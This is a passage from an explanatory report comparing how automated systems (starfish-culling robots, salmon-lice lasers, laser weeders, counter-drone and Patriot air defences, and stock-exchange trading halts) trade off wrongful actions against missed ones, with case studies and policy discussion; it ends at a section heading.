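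A likely reason for its absence is that finding a starfish takes far longer than injecting it. The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority reports that divers killed 64,879 starfish in 17,528 hours underwater in 2025–26, or one every 16 minutes. COTSbot's five-second injection saves little of that time. A robot could search at night and for up to eight hours, but many starfish hide in crevices. The designers expected RangerBots to kill the easy ones and leave divers to pull out the rest with hooks.

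Funding also went to other work. *Design of the COTS Control Innovation Program* (Fletcher, Bonin and colleagues, 2021), a plan for research on new control methods, lists the question of whether remotely operated vehicles could cull starfish too deep for divers and marks it "Not pursued". The program did pay for the towed cameras, which help crews decide where to send divers. The marine park authority received three sets in mid-2025.

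Bainbridge and colleagues tuned their classifier to miss few starfish, even if it often flags sponges and corals that resemble half-hidden ones. A person checks what the towed cameras find, so a false positive only means a second look. Dayoub's stated goal for COTSbot was to avoid false positives altogether, because the robot would inject whatever animal it mistook for a starfish. Even when the target was a real starfish, a badly aimed injection could leave the needle stuck in coral until a diver freed it. Engineers would need a stricter threshold if they connected the towed cameras' classifier to a needle.

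### Lasers in salmon cages

Salmon lice are parasites that live on the skin of salmon. Norwegian farms must keep the average below 0.5 adult female lice per fish, or 0.2 while young wild salmon migrate to sea. The Norwegian company Stingray sells a device that hangs under a buoy in the cage and films passing fish. When its software detects a louse, the device fires a laser pulse meant to kill it without hurting the salmon. The software also has to recognize the fish's eye, which it could mistake for a louse.

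*Salmon lice survive the straight shooter*, by Bui, Geitung and colleagues, reports an independent 54-day test of the system in the winter of 2018–19. The test used six cages at a commercial farm, each with about 160,000 salmon. Stingray installed two lasers in each of three cages, and its staff operated them remotely for about 20 hours a day. A pair typically fired about 20,000 pulses a day, or one every three or four seconds.

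| | Cages with lasers | Cages without |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile lice per fish at the end | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| Adult female lice per fish at the end | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Fish that died during the trial | 0.98% | 1.05% |
| Sampled fish with severe skin damage | 0 | 3 |
| Sampled fish with severe eye damage | 5 | 2 |

The lasers made no detectable difference to the number of lice. If every pulse had killed a louse, they would have removed between 4% and 38% of the mobile lice each day. Either many pulses hit something else or they hit lice without killing them. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to the detection data. They found a few live lice with damage that a laser could have caused.

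They also found no significant harm to the salmon, but their sample was too small to rule out rare injuries. They scored the skin and eyes of 607 fish, of which about 300 presumably came from the cages with lasers. Over the whole trial, the lasers fired about 2.5 million pulses among about 480,000 fish. If one pulse in a thousand had injured an eye, each on a different fish, 2,500 salmon would have been hurt, but a sample of 300 would have included only one or two of them. The five severe eye cases in the cages with lasers, against two in the cages without, are weak evidence of harm, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance almost half the time if the lasers had no effect.

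In *Stingray defends louse laser's track record*, Fletcher reports that Stingray's general manager called the results "misleading". The trial covered one farm and one winter, and all the cages had snorkels. In a snorkel cage, a net roof holds the salmon below the depth where lice are most common, and the fish swim to the surface through a tube whose walls keep lice out. Bui and colleagues had already answered part of this objection, noting that the water was fairly clear and that confining the fish to a smaller space could bring more of them within range of the lasers.

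More recent evidence is favourable but comes from the lasers' maker, Stingray. *Control of salmon lice through optical delousing in commercial salmonid aquaculture* (Worm, Bulla and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the company and the University of Bergen, covers commercial farms along the Norwegian coast. Farms with lasers needed significantly fewer other delousing treatments, according to the company's summary, reported in Fish Farming Expert's *Significantly fewer treatments needed at farms with lice lasers*. Farms that buy lasers may also be run differently from other farms, which makes such comparisons harder to interpret than a trial with matched cages.

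The usual alternatives to lasers include pumping fish through warm water and removing lice mechanically, both of which can injure the fish. A laser that spared each salmon one such treatment could do more good than harm, even if it occasionally injured fish. But if it kills few lice, the salmon risk being hit by stray pulses and still need the treatment. The independent trial's result therefore matters for the salmon's welfare as well as the farmer's budget. Stingray (2026) reports that its system now covers 20–25% of the farmed salmon in Norway.

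### Machines that burn or spray weeds

The American company Carbon Robotics makes a laser weeder that a tractor pulls over the crop. Cameras photograph the plants, a neural network distinguishes weeds from crop, and lasers burn each weed at its growing point. The machine works best on weeds with no more than two true leaves, because small weeds take less time and energy to kill. According to UC Weed Science, a University of California blog, the machine can remove weeds right beside a crop plant, which are the most expensive to remove by other means. An aiming error is most likely to burn the crop when the laser targets these weeds.

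Researchers at Rutgers and Cornell universities tested a demonstration model on peas, spinach and beets in 2024 (Rutgers, *Blast Them*, 2025). The lasers cut the total weight of weeds by more than 97% compared with untreated plots (Rutgers, 2026). Crop injury was about 1% in peas and 2–3% in spinach and beets. Weed scientists usually estimate injury as the overall damage to a plot, so 1% does not necessarily mean that the machine hit one plant in a hundred. The injury could come from the software mistaking a pea for a weed or from the laser scorching a pea beside a correctly identified weed, and the figure does not separate the two.

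Spot sprayers, such as John Deere's See & Spray, also use cameras to find weeds, but they spray herbicide from a nozzle instead of firing a laser. The harm from a false positive depends partly on the herbicide. If the crop tolerates it, the mistake only wastes a little spray, much as a woylie's tolerance of 1080 protects it from the Felixer. If the herbicide kills any plant it hits, the mistake can kill a crop plant, as it would with a laser.

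### Half a per cent of a million plants

If a laser weeder crosses a field of a million crop plants and destroys 0.5% of them, the grower loses 5,000 plants. Leaving aside the price of the machine, the grower is still better off if weeds, herbicide damage or a hand-weeding crew would have cost more than 0.5% of the harvest's value.

There is some evidence that they would. Carbon Robotics' *Laser Weeding Results* quotes findings from the Rutgers and Cornell trials that crops produced over 30% more plant matter when lasers replaced herbicides. It also quotes a grower, Triangle Farms, whose yields of organic spinach and some lettuces usually rose by 10–15%. Western Growers, which published the case study, attributes this to the laser damaging the crop less than hand-weeding does, and to the farm no longer ploughing under fields that are too weedy to harvest. One grower's report is weak evidence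 for the size of the gain. But these yields already reflect any plants that the laser burned, and even a tenth of the reported increase would outweigh a 0.5% loss.

The answer can change if the grower runs the machine repeatedly. At an error rate of 0.5% a pass, three passes would destroy about 14,900 plants if the errors were independent. The machine also finds fewer weeds on each pass, while the number of crop plants at risk hardly falls. Eventually another pass would destroy more of the harvest than the remaining weeds would.

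Where the losses fall also matters. If 5,000 missing plants are scattered across a field, their neighbours may partly fill the gaps, but losing 5,000 from one bed could leave it bare. A dirty camera or a crop variety new to the software could cause such a cluster. Carbon Robotics has more than 150 machines on over 100 farms, according to *Precision Agriculture Digital Digest* (2026), so a faulty software update could cause the same damage on many farms at once.

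If the losses are spread evenly, though, the total is a poor guide to how serious they are. If 100 farms each grow a million plants and lose 0.5% of them, half a million plants are gone, but each farm has lost only a small share of its crop and has had the benefit of weeding. This reasoning works less well for salmon than for lettuce, because one lettuce can replace another, but a fish that loses an eye gains nothing from the health of the others.

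### Buyers, makers and regulators

The buyer of a weeding machine largely decides how many mistakes are acceptable. A grower can walk through the field, count the burned crop plants and stop using a machine that destroys too many. A Carbon Robotics representative told Organic Grower (2026) that about a quarter of the company's customers buy a second weeder, which suggests that many find the losses tolerable.

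Salmon farmers also judge lasers by their own trials. The Norwegian company Nordlaks tested them at two sites, called the results "sensational" and bought 50, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Nordlaks invests in 50 Stingray lice lasers after "sensational" trial results*. The company's evidence was that its largest site had needed no other delousing that year. Farmers can count lice and delousing treatments, but they cannot easily see how many laser pulses hit healthy fish.

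The developers chose their own goal of avoiding false positives, but anyone who tests an injecting robot on the reef also needs permission. Dunn describes a permit that the marine park authority gave another company in 2016 to test an underwater vehicle with an injector arm. The permit required environmental supervision on site, and the authority chose the test area. Such supervision can limit the damage from an unproven machine without an agreed error rate.

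Regulators publish thresholds for pest numbers. Norway's limit is 0.5 adult female lice per fish. The marine park authority considers starfish numbers low enough for coral to grow if divers find fewer than 0.04 a minute on reefs with less than 40% coral cover, or fewer than 0.08 on reefs with more. These thresholds limit the harm from missed pests, whatever method people use to kill them, but not how often a machine may hit something else. To check how often a lice-killing laser does so, an inspector would need the images that triggered a random sample of its pulses. Stingray collects such images and uses them to train its software.

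## Counter-drone and air-defence systems

One wrongful shot by an air-defence crew can kill everyone aboard an aircraft. American Patriot missiles killed two British airmen and an American pilot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Counter-drone systems, which armies and police use against small unmanned aircraft, mostly put property at risk, but their beams, bullets and debris can also hurt bystanders. Before firing, a crew has to work out what an object is, whose it is and what it is about to do, often in a minute or less.

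### From detection to the decision to fire

Radar finds an object by sending out radio waves and measuring the echo, which gives the object's distance and speed. Radio receivers can pick up the signals between a drone and its operator, and cameras provide an image. Because radar also detects birds and balloons, many systems check one sensor against another.

Software joins successive detections into a track, a running estimate of one object's position, speed and course. It then classifies the track by comparing it with how known objects fly, much as a Felixer compares an animal's height and walking speed with a cat's. The classes might be bird, balloon and drone for a small, slow object, or airliner, fighter and missile for a fast one.

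The next step is to find out whose aircraft it is. Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, a radio that sends a coded reply when it receives a coded signal. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because transponders fail, crews load the wrong codes and civilian aircraft don't carry military transponders. Suppose that friendly aircraft outnumber enemy ones by 100 to 1, that 2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply, and that enemy aircraft never reply. There would then be two silent friendly aircraft for every silent enemy one, so a crew that fired at every silent aircraft would be wrong two times in three.

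A person or a program then decides whether to engage. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines the options for the American military. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the target, although the machine may find, track and recommend it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input. The directive calls an autonomous weapon operator-supervised if an operator can step in and stop it. An operator-supervised weapon works like the Jewel defibrillator, which acts unless somebody stops it, while a semi-autonomous weapon is closer to a defibrillator that acts only when somebody presses a button.

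### Jammers, nets, lasers and missiles

Crews can choose among several ways to stop a drone, and some leave more room than others to correct a mistake.

| Means | What it does to the target | Can the crew correct a mistake? | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming or taking over the radio link | Cuts the drone off from its operator, or gives it a new one | Often, if the drone lands intact | Interference with other radio or navigation equipment |
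| Net | Catches the drone | Often, if the drone survives | A falling drone |
| Interceptor drone | Rams the target | Until the collision | Two falling drones |
| High-powered microwaves | Disables the electronics | Rarely | A falling drone; damage to other electronics |
| Laser | Heats the target until it fails | Only in the first moments | A beam that continues past the target; a falling drone |
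| Gun | Hits the target with bullets | No | Stray bullets and debris |
| Missile | Destroys the target | Rarely, if the crew can destroy the missile in flight | Debris, or a missile that misses |

Jamming a friendly drone may lose its owner no more than a flight, so a crew can reasonably jam on weaker evidence than it would need to fire a missile. The same reasoning gave the cat trap a higher threshold than the defibrillator, and here *L* is smaller for the jammer than for the missile. A crew can also jam first and fire only if the drone keeps coming.

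A laser can cause harm beyond its target. In October 2024 Jason Mayes, a test official at US Northern Command, the military headquarters that defends North America, said the biggest concern was what the beam does after it passes the drone. He said it could reach passing aircraft, satellites or "hikers up on a hill" (Altman, 2026, *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use*).

Falling debris changes the calculation in another way, because it comes down even when the classification was right. Suppose that every shot does harm *D* to people and property below, on top of the usual gain *B* from a right action and loss *L* from a wrongful one. A right action now gains only *B* − *D*, and a wrongful one loses *L* + *D*, so the threshold becomes:

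*p* > (*L* + *D*) / (*L* + *B*)

If *B* is 4 and *L* is 1, a crew firing over empty desert, where *D* is zero, should fire when the object is more than 20% likely to be hostile. Over a suburb where *D* is 3, the threshold rises to 80%. Once *D* reaches *B*, the crew should not fire even at a drone that is certainly hostile. *D* includes only the harm that firing adds, so it excludes the wreckage of a drone that would have crashed into the suburb anyway.

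A weapon fired at a drone can itself fall and cause damage on the ground. When Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, something wrecked the roof of a house in the village of Wyryki, though nobody was hurt. A Polish minister, Tomasz Siemoniak, later said the evidence pointed to a missile from one of Poland's own aircraft.

### The laser near Fort Bliss

In early February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) staff fired a laser near El Paso, Texas, at what they thought was a Mexican cartel's drone. The Army had lent them the weapon, a LOCUST laser made by AeroVironment. According to Altman, this was the first publicly known operational use of a laser against an object in American skies.

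The White House insisted that the United States had shot down a cartel drone. Altman cites multiple news reports that the laser brought down a Mylar party balloon. According to the Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), the laser did not hit a target. Neither press account supports the White House's claim. They disagree about whether the laser hit anything, but the crew could have aimed at a balloon and missed.

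A lost balloon costs almost nothing, but uncertainty about the laser's danger to other aircraft did the damage. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages civilian air traffic, had been assessing that danger. The New York Times, which Altman quotes, reported that FAA officials had warned the Pentagon that they would have to close nearby airspace if they did not get enough time and information to finish the assessment.

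The Pentagon let Customs and Border Protection (CBP) use an anti-drone laser without notifying the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to *Pentagon and FAA to conduct anti-drone laser tests* (Ding, 2026). The FAA closed the airspace over El Paso, a city of nearly 700,000 people, for a few hours, which led to cancelled flights and stranded travellers. The FAA could not undo a shot already fired, but it could keep planes away from later ones and reopen the airspace afterwards.

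The division of legal powers helps explain why a border agency was firing an Army weapon. One federal law lets the military act against drones that threaten its own installations and missions, but does not put it in charge of domestic airspace as a whole. Another gives the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice limited powers to protect particular facilities. Each agency had part of the authority, and the FAA was responsible for all other air traffic. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy denied that poor communication had caused the airspace closure and said the closure was not a mistake. Members of Congress called the episode another example of agencies failing to coordinate.

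### The shoot-down of February 26

About two weeks after the El Paso closure, the military fired a laser itself and destroyed a drone that belonged to CBP. In a joint statement, the Pentagon, the FAA and CBP described the target as a "seemingly threatening" aircraft in military airspace and said the engagement took place far from populated areas and commercial flights. The statement did not name the drone's owner, which members of Congress disclosed after officials had notified them.

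The FAA closed the airspace around Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. This closure was smaller than the earlier one and did not affect commercial flights. Three senior House Democrats said their heads were "exploding over the news" and accused the administration of sidestepping a bipartisan bill to train drone operators and improve communication between the agencies. Senator Tammy Duckworth called for an independent investigation.

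It is unclear from the published accounts why the drone seemed threatening, or whether anybody asked CBP about it before firing. The two organizations were working on the same border against the same cartels, and one had just been using the other's laser, so a phone call to CBP would probably have provided the information needed to prevent the shot.

Heavy drone traffic on that border makes such encounters likely. Officials told Congress that they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of it in the last six months of 2024, or about 150 a day. If one in a hundred had belonged to an American agency, crews would have encountered a friendly drone more than once a day on average. They would need a current list of friendly flights, because they could not determine a drone's owner from its track.

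### Tests, new powers and the November agreement

The Pentagon and the FAA held laser tests at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on the weekend of March 7–8. The military said the tests were to "specifically address FAA safety concerns", meaning the danger to other aircraft. By November the agencies had completed a safety assessment of the military's laser and imposed a temporary flight restriction along the southern border, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026).

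A flight restriction also makes each decision to fire more likely to be right, because if hobbyists and survey companies stay away, a larger share of the remaining drones are hostile. Wayne and colleagues did something similar when they moved a Felixer away from a spot with many woylies. But a restriction doesn't protect a government drone that has permission to be there, which was the kind the military shot down.

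After the lasers returned to use, one destroyed 11 drones in less than two weeks, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%*. Military officials, who supplied the figures, linked this to a 75% fall in the number of drones probing the border. Judging how many of the decisions to fire were correct would also require establishing whose drones were destroyed. In October the Pentagon named four directed-energy weapons, which include lasers and microwaves, as the first it would field and test at bases in the United States (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*).

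The SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, extended counter-drone powers to certain state, local, tribal and territorial agencies. These agencies must have federal certification and work under federal training and oversight. Scott Shtofman of the drone industry's trade association told Altman that the law is "not a blanket nationwide shoot down power" and applies only to defined threats. Even so, each additional agency with a jammer needs to know which drones the others are flying.

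In November 2026 the Departments of Transportation, War, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice signed an agreement on how to evaluate and deploy counter-drone technology. The departments will work with the FAA and the communications regulator on new systems. The FAA will quickly review each proposed system and assess its risks, and it may restrict airspace for added protection. These terms directly address the February dispute over the beam. The agreement may do less to prevent a repeat of February 26, because the published summary mentions no error rate for misidentified drones and no shared register of government flights.

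Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was meanwhile pushing for speed. In a memo dated November 5, he told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). He has a point, because people usually notice a missed action only after a drone does damage, and an official who refuses every request never appears in the accident statistics. However, an official who must record every refusal, but has no matching entry for wrongful approvals, will probably approve more requests. In terms of the cost rule, the memo raises the official's estimate of *B* but not of *L*.

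### The Patriot deaths of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. According to an inquiry summary that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the battery's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed it was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed.

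The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered the many such missiles in service around the world. Criteria based on the threat from Iraq would have been much tighter. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew could not easily check with anyone who had a wider view of the sky. The crew thought that waiting could get them killed, but the inquiry concluded that if they had held fire a little longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

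On April 2, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because nearby radars were interfering with one another. An officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers from standby to ready, intending only to prepare for a decision on whether to fire. But the battery was in automatic firing mode, so it fired at the false target without a further command once the launchers were ready. The missiles then homed in on White's aircraft.

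The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in 2005. It judged the system a substantial success against ballistic missiles but named three shortcomings that contributed to the friendly-fire deaths. The IFF equipment performed very poorly, a problem earlier exercises had exposed. The batteries were poorly connected to the rest of the air-defence network, so crews could not compare their tracks with anyone else's. The system also operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack with no time for discussion, but in Iraq enemy missiles were infrequent and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions.

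Its figures show that targets were rare. In about 30 days, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 sorties for each missile. The two shoot-downs amount to one wrongful action per 20,500 sorties, or about 0.005%. Australia's limit for the Felixer is a hundred times higher. But if the Patriots engaged only the nine missiles and two aircraft, 18% of their engagements were wrongful.

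Counting sorties also understates the number of opportunities for a mistake. About 60 batteries were deployed and many of them detected the same aircraft, so the board estimated that the opportunities ran into the millions. If there were two million, the error rate would be one in a million. By the rule of three, the Army would have needed three million error-free observations to show in advance that the rate was that low. Even at that rate, it could have expected two shoot-downs over two million opportunities.

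### Friendly fire since 2024

More recent cases involve fewer deaths but the same difficulty with identification. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy F/A-18s in the Red Sea after mistaking them for cruise missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi movement. It destroyed one, whose crew of two ejected and survived, and narrowly missed the other. In findings the Navy released a year later, investigators judged the captain's decision to fire wrong given all the information available to him, and criticized the lack of training and coordination between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier group.

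On the night of March 1, 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Iran was attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones at the time. All six crew members ejected and survived. The command's first announcement did not explain how the misidentification happened, so the case is better evidence of how hard it is to identify aircraft in crowded skies than of how automated systems fail.

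A person made the final decision aboard the Gettysburg, but having a person decide does not restore a missing IFF reply or correct an inaccurate picture of where friendly aircraft are. Psychologists have also found that people tend to defer to automated advice.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American military has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and the current public version took effect in January 2023. It requires every weapon's design to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. That phrase does not require a person to approve each shot. The directive also does not ban any particular weapon, as the official responsible for it told reporters when the revised version came out, according to Breaking Defense. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels" has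 lacked a clear definition.

The directive is more specific about design and testing. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get more input from the operator. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Any change to the system after initial operational testing requires further tests to check that the change has not degraded critical safety features. This retesting requirement is stricter than the New South Wales order on the Felixer, which does not cover software changes.

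Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before the military fields them. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment are substantially different. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Legislative text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, would require the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason.

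Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review at all:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed ships and vehicles, by intercepting attacks that are too fast or too numerous for slower methods
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

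For both kinds of operator-supervised weapon, the exemption covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, not people. Most air-defence and counter-drone systems fall into one of the listed categories. They must still pass the tests and a legal review, and the military must document why the exemption applies.

The defensive exemptions have a good reason, since a ship's crew under missile attack may die if the weapon waits. But they depend on what the weapon is meant to hit, and a weapon designed only to hit objects can still kill people. The battery that killed White had misclassified his aircraft as a ballistic missile, which is materiel. The exemptions are therefore a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do.

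The directive contains no numerical error rate. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean eliminating the risk by never engaging. One senior official must oversee the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive does not state any. A single figure for every weapon would make little sense, because a jammer and a Patriot do very different amounts of harm. The defibrillator goals set a separate figure for each kind of case. A similar table for an air-defence system could set separate error limits for firing at airliners, friendly fighters and friendly drones.

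The rules also apply only within the department that issued them. CBP belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, so the directive did not bind the agency when it fired the Army's laser near Fort Bliss.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that, but no new version appears to have been published by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter to Hegseth that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might respond by restricting American use of their bases (Gallego, 2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the new version should cover the software that chooses targets and assigns weapons to them, as well as the drone or missile that does the damage. The Patriot cases support this, because the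 fatal error came from the software rather than the missile.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law. It would also require systems to have fail-safe mechanisms, give operators a way to stop an engagement, and record how they selected each target. A new repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses would supply some of the missing figures on wrongful actions, to compare with Hegseth's record of delays. The committee assigned performance checks to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two thirds.

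### Swarms and crowded skies

Supporters of automatic engagement argue that human confirmation takes time that defenders don't have. CSIS reports that Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025 alone, and argues that human operators cannot keep up with the volume of data and the pace of decisions that unmanned warfare will bring. If a radar detects 20 drones 100 seconds before they arrive, an operator who checks them one at a time has five seconds for each, which is only enough to accept what the screen shows. Requiring confirmation could then let some drones through to kill people, while the operator adds little protection for anyone else.

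Critics reply that identification is hardest at these moments, because an attack fills the sky with interceptors and friendly aircraft as well as enemy ones. The Kuwaiti shoot-downs happened during such an attack. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September went further, warning that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. If they are right, requiring human confirmation could make a system look safer than it is.

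Some opponents of autonomous weapons accept them in the air. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in which he authorized his soldiers to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy. Two American Rangers were wounded. He concludes that people should keep the decision to kill in ground combat, but accepts that autonomy may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little clutter. This description fits a warship alone at sea under missile attack much better than it fits Iraq in 2003, where the airspace was structured but coalition aircraft flew thousands of sorties for every missile the Patriots engaged.

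Defenders have little time to make decisions during an attack, but they can often make some of them beforehand. A commander can close an area to friendly flights, then switch on automatic engagement for the few minutes that a swarm is present. An operator can also approve a group of targets at once. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if the operator selects a discrete group, such as a particular formation of aircraft, and lets the weapon engage its members. One decision can then cover 20 drones, and the operator has the whole 100 seconds to check whether anything friendly is among them. A friendly aircraft that flies into the group after the approval would still be in danger, so the weapon would need to check each member again before firing.

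International rules are at a much earlier stage. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014 without producing a treaty. In November 2026 they decided to start drafting rules, though the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. The drafters will have to decide how far the rules should apply to defensive weapons like the Patriot, which many countries already own and would be reluctant to give up.

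## Automated trading halts

American stock exchanges can automatically halt trading in a company's shares. Under the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) rules, software keeps prices within a band around their recent average. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange suspends trading for five minutes. Like a Felixer, the system acts on a simple classification with no person involved. But a trading halt ends by itself, unlike killing an animal or burning a plant, so many more false alarms are acceptable. The exchanges publish how often the system raises an alarm and how often it acts.

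The software has to handle two kinds of price change. Sometimes investors have learned something that makes the company worth less, such as the failure of a drug trial. At other times there is a liquidity gap, in which a large seller briefly runs out of buyers and the price drops although nobody's opinion of the company has changed. The exchanges designed the 15-second wait for liquidity gaps and the five-minute pause for real changes in value.

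### From the reference price to the auction

The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes how software sets a price band for each share. The software calculates a reference price, which is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, and sets a band above and below it. It updates the reference price only if the new average differs by at least 1% and at least 30 seconds have passed since the last change. The band's width depends on the share's previous closing price and its tier. Tier 1 covers companies in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, two indexes of large American firms, plus the most heavily traded exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange. Tier 2 covers nearly everything else.

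| Previous closing price | Tier 1 band | Tier 2 band |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

For Tier 1 shares, and for Tier 2 shares below $3, the bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

A Tier 1 share with a reference price of $25 may trade only within five per cent of that price, a band from $23.75 to $26.25. Suppose a fund starts selling a large block. It uses up the bids at $24.90, then those at $24.50, until the lowest offer is $23.75 and the highest bid is $23.50. The fund cannot accept that bid because it is outside the band. The share is now in a limit state, and a 15-second clock starts.

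Anyone who thinks the share is worth more than $23.75 can still buy it at that price. If buyers take all the shares offered at that price, or the sellers withdraw, the limit state ends and trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which applies to every American market. Traders use the pause to cancel old orders and enter new ones. The listing exchange then holds an auction that matches the waiting orders at a single price, which becomes the new reference. If the auction price is $22, the new band runs from $20.90 to $23.10. A share that has really lost value can therefore reach its new price in stages.

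### What a 15-second wait filters out

In 2025, shares entered a limit state 97,195 times, and exchanges declared 10,763 pauses. About 89% of limit states cleared during the wait before a pause. Without that wait, exchanges would have halted trading more often, but less than nine times as often, because a share can enter and leave a limit state many times in a few minutes, and an immediate pause would have prevented the repeats.

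Waiting improves the decision without improving the classifier. If the price fell because of a liquidity gap, shares at $23.75 are a bargain and somebody will probably buy them within seconds, but nobody will if the company has just announced a disaster. This is the option value of a second look, which also favoured waiting in the cat trap example. The information also arrives quickly. More than 90% of limit states end in under five seconds, according to *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, made the rules permanent.

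Waiting also does little harm, because the band blocks the worst trades in the meantime. Nobody can sell the $25 share for $15 during those 15 seconds. A Felixer has no equivalent, because a cat has usually gone after 15 seconds.

The wait used to filter out an even larger share of the alarms. In their study for the SEC, *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, Moise and Flaherty (2017) counted about 960,000 limit states. Nearly all were in Tier 2 during less than four months of 2014, and only 0.2% of the Tier 2 limit states lasted the full 15 seconds. Many of the alarms probably came from faulty reference prices, which the exchanges later corrected. Fewer of today's alarms clear by themselves, partly because fewer are spurious.

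The remaining pauses took up about 0.005% of trading time in 2025. At five minutes each, they added up to about 900 hours, while the roughly 11,000 securities under the plan were open for a combined total of about 18 million hours.

### How many pauses were needless?

A share that is paused after the 15 seconds may still have been in a liquidity gap. To find out how often this happened, Moise and Flaherty compared the last price before a pause with the price a minute after trading resumed. They counted a price within 5% of the earlier one (10% for Tier 2) as a reversal, a sign that the share's value had not really changed.

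For Tier 1 shares in 2014, 87% of pauses ended in a reversal. For Tier 2 shares, the researchers set aside 53% of pauses because trading beforehand was too thin. Another 46% ended in a reversal and only 1% clearly led to a lasting change in price, so almost all the Tier 2 pauses they could judge ended in a reversal.

This does not establish a false alarm rate of 87% or more. Tier 1 shares averaged 0.21 pauses a day, or only about 16 in the whole period. The test is also loose. A share that last traded at $23.75 before the pause, reopened at $23.75 and stayed there would count as a reversal, although it had recovered none of its loss. And the pause itself may have caused a recovery, if the auction brought in the missing buyers. A ranger can check a Felixer's photograph to see whether the target was a cat, but there is no such check on what a share would have done if trading had continued.

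Even if 87% of pauses really were needless, the system would still do more good than harm as long as a needed pause did about seven times as much good as a needless one did harm. That is plausible when a needless pause only stops trading for five minutes, but a Felixer that was wrong in 87% of its firings would be indefensible almost anywhere.

Perhaps for this reason, neither the annual report nor the SEC's order sets a maximum for needless pauses. The committee that runs the plan counts limit states and pauses by time of day, type of security and volatility, and compares them with the year before. In 2025 limit states rose by 29% and pauses by 22%, and the committee saw no need to change the bands. Its figures are far more complete than those published for laser pulses in salmon cages, but they do not separate needless pauses from the rest.

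### August 24, 2015

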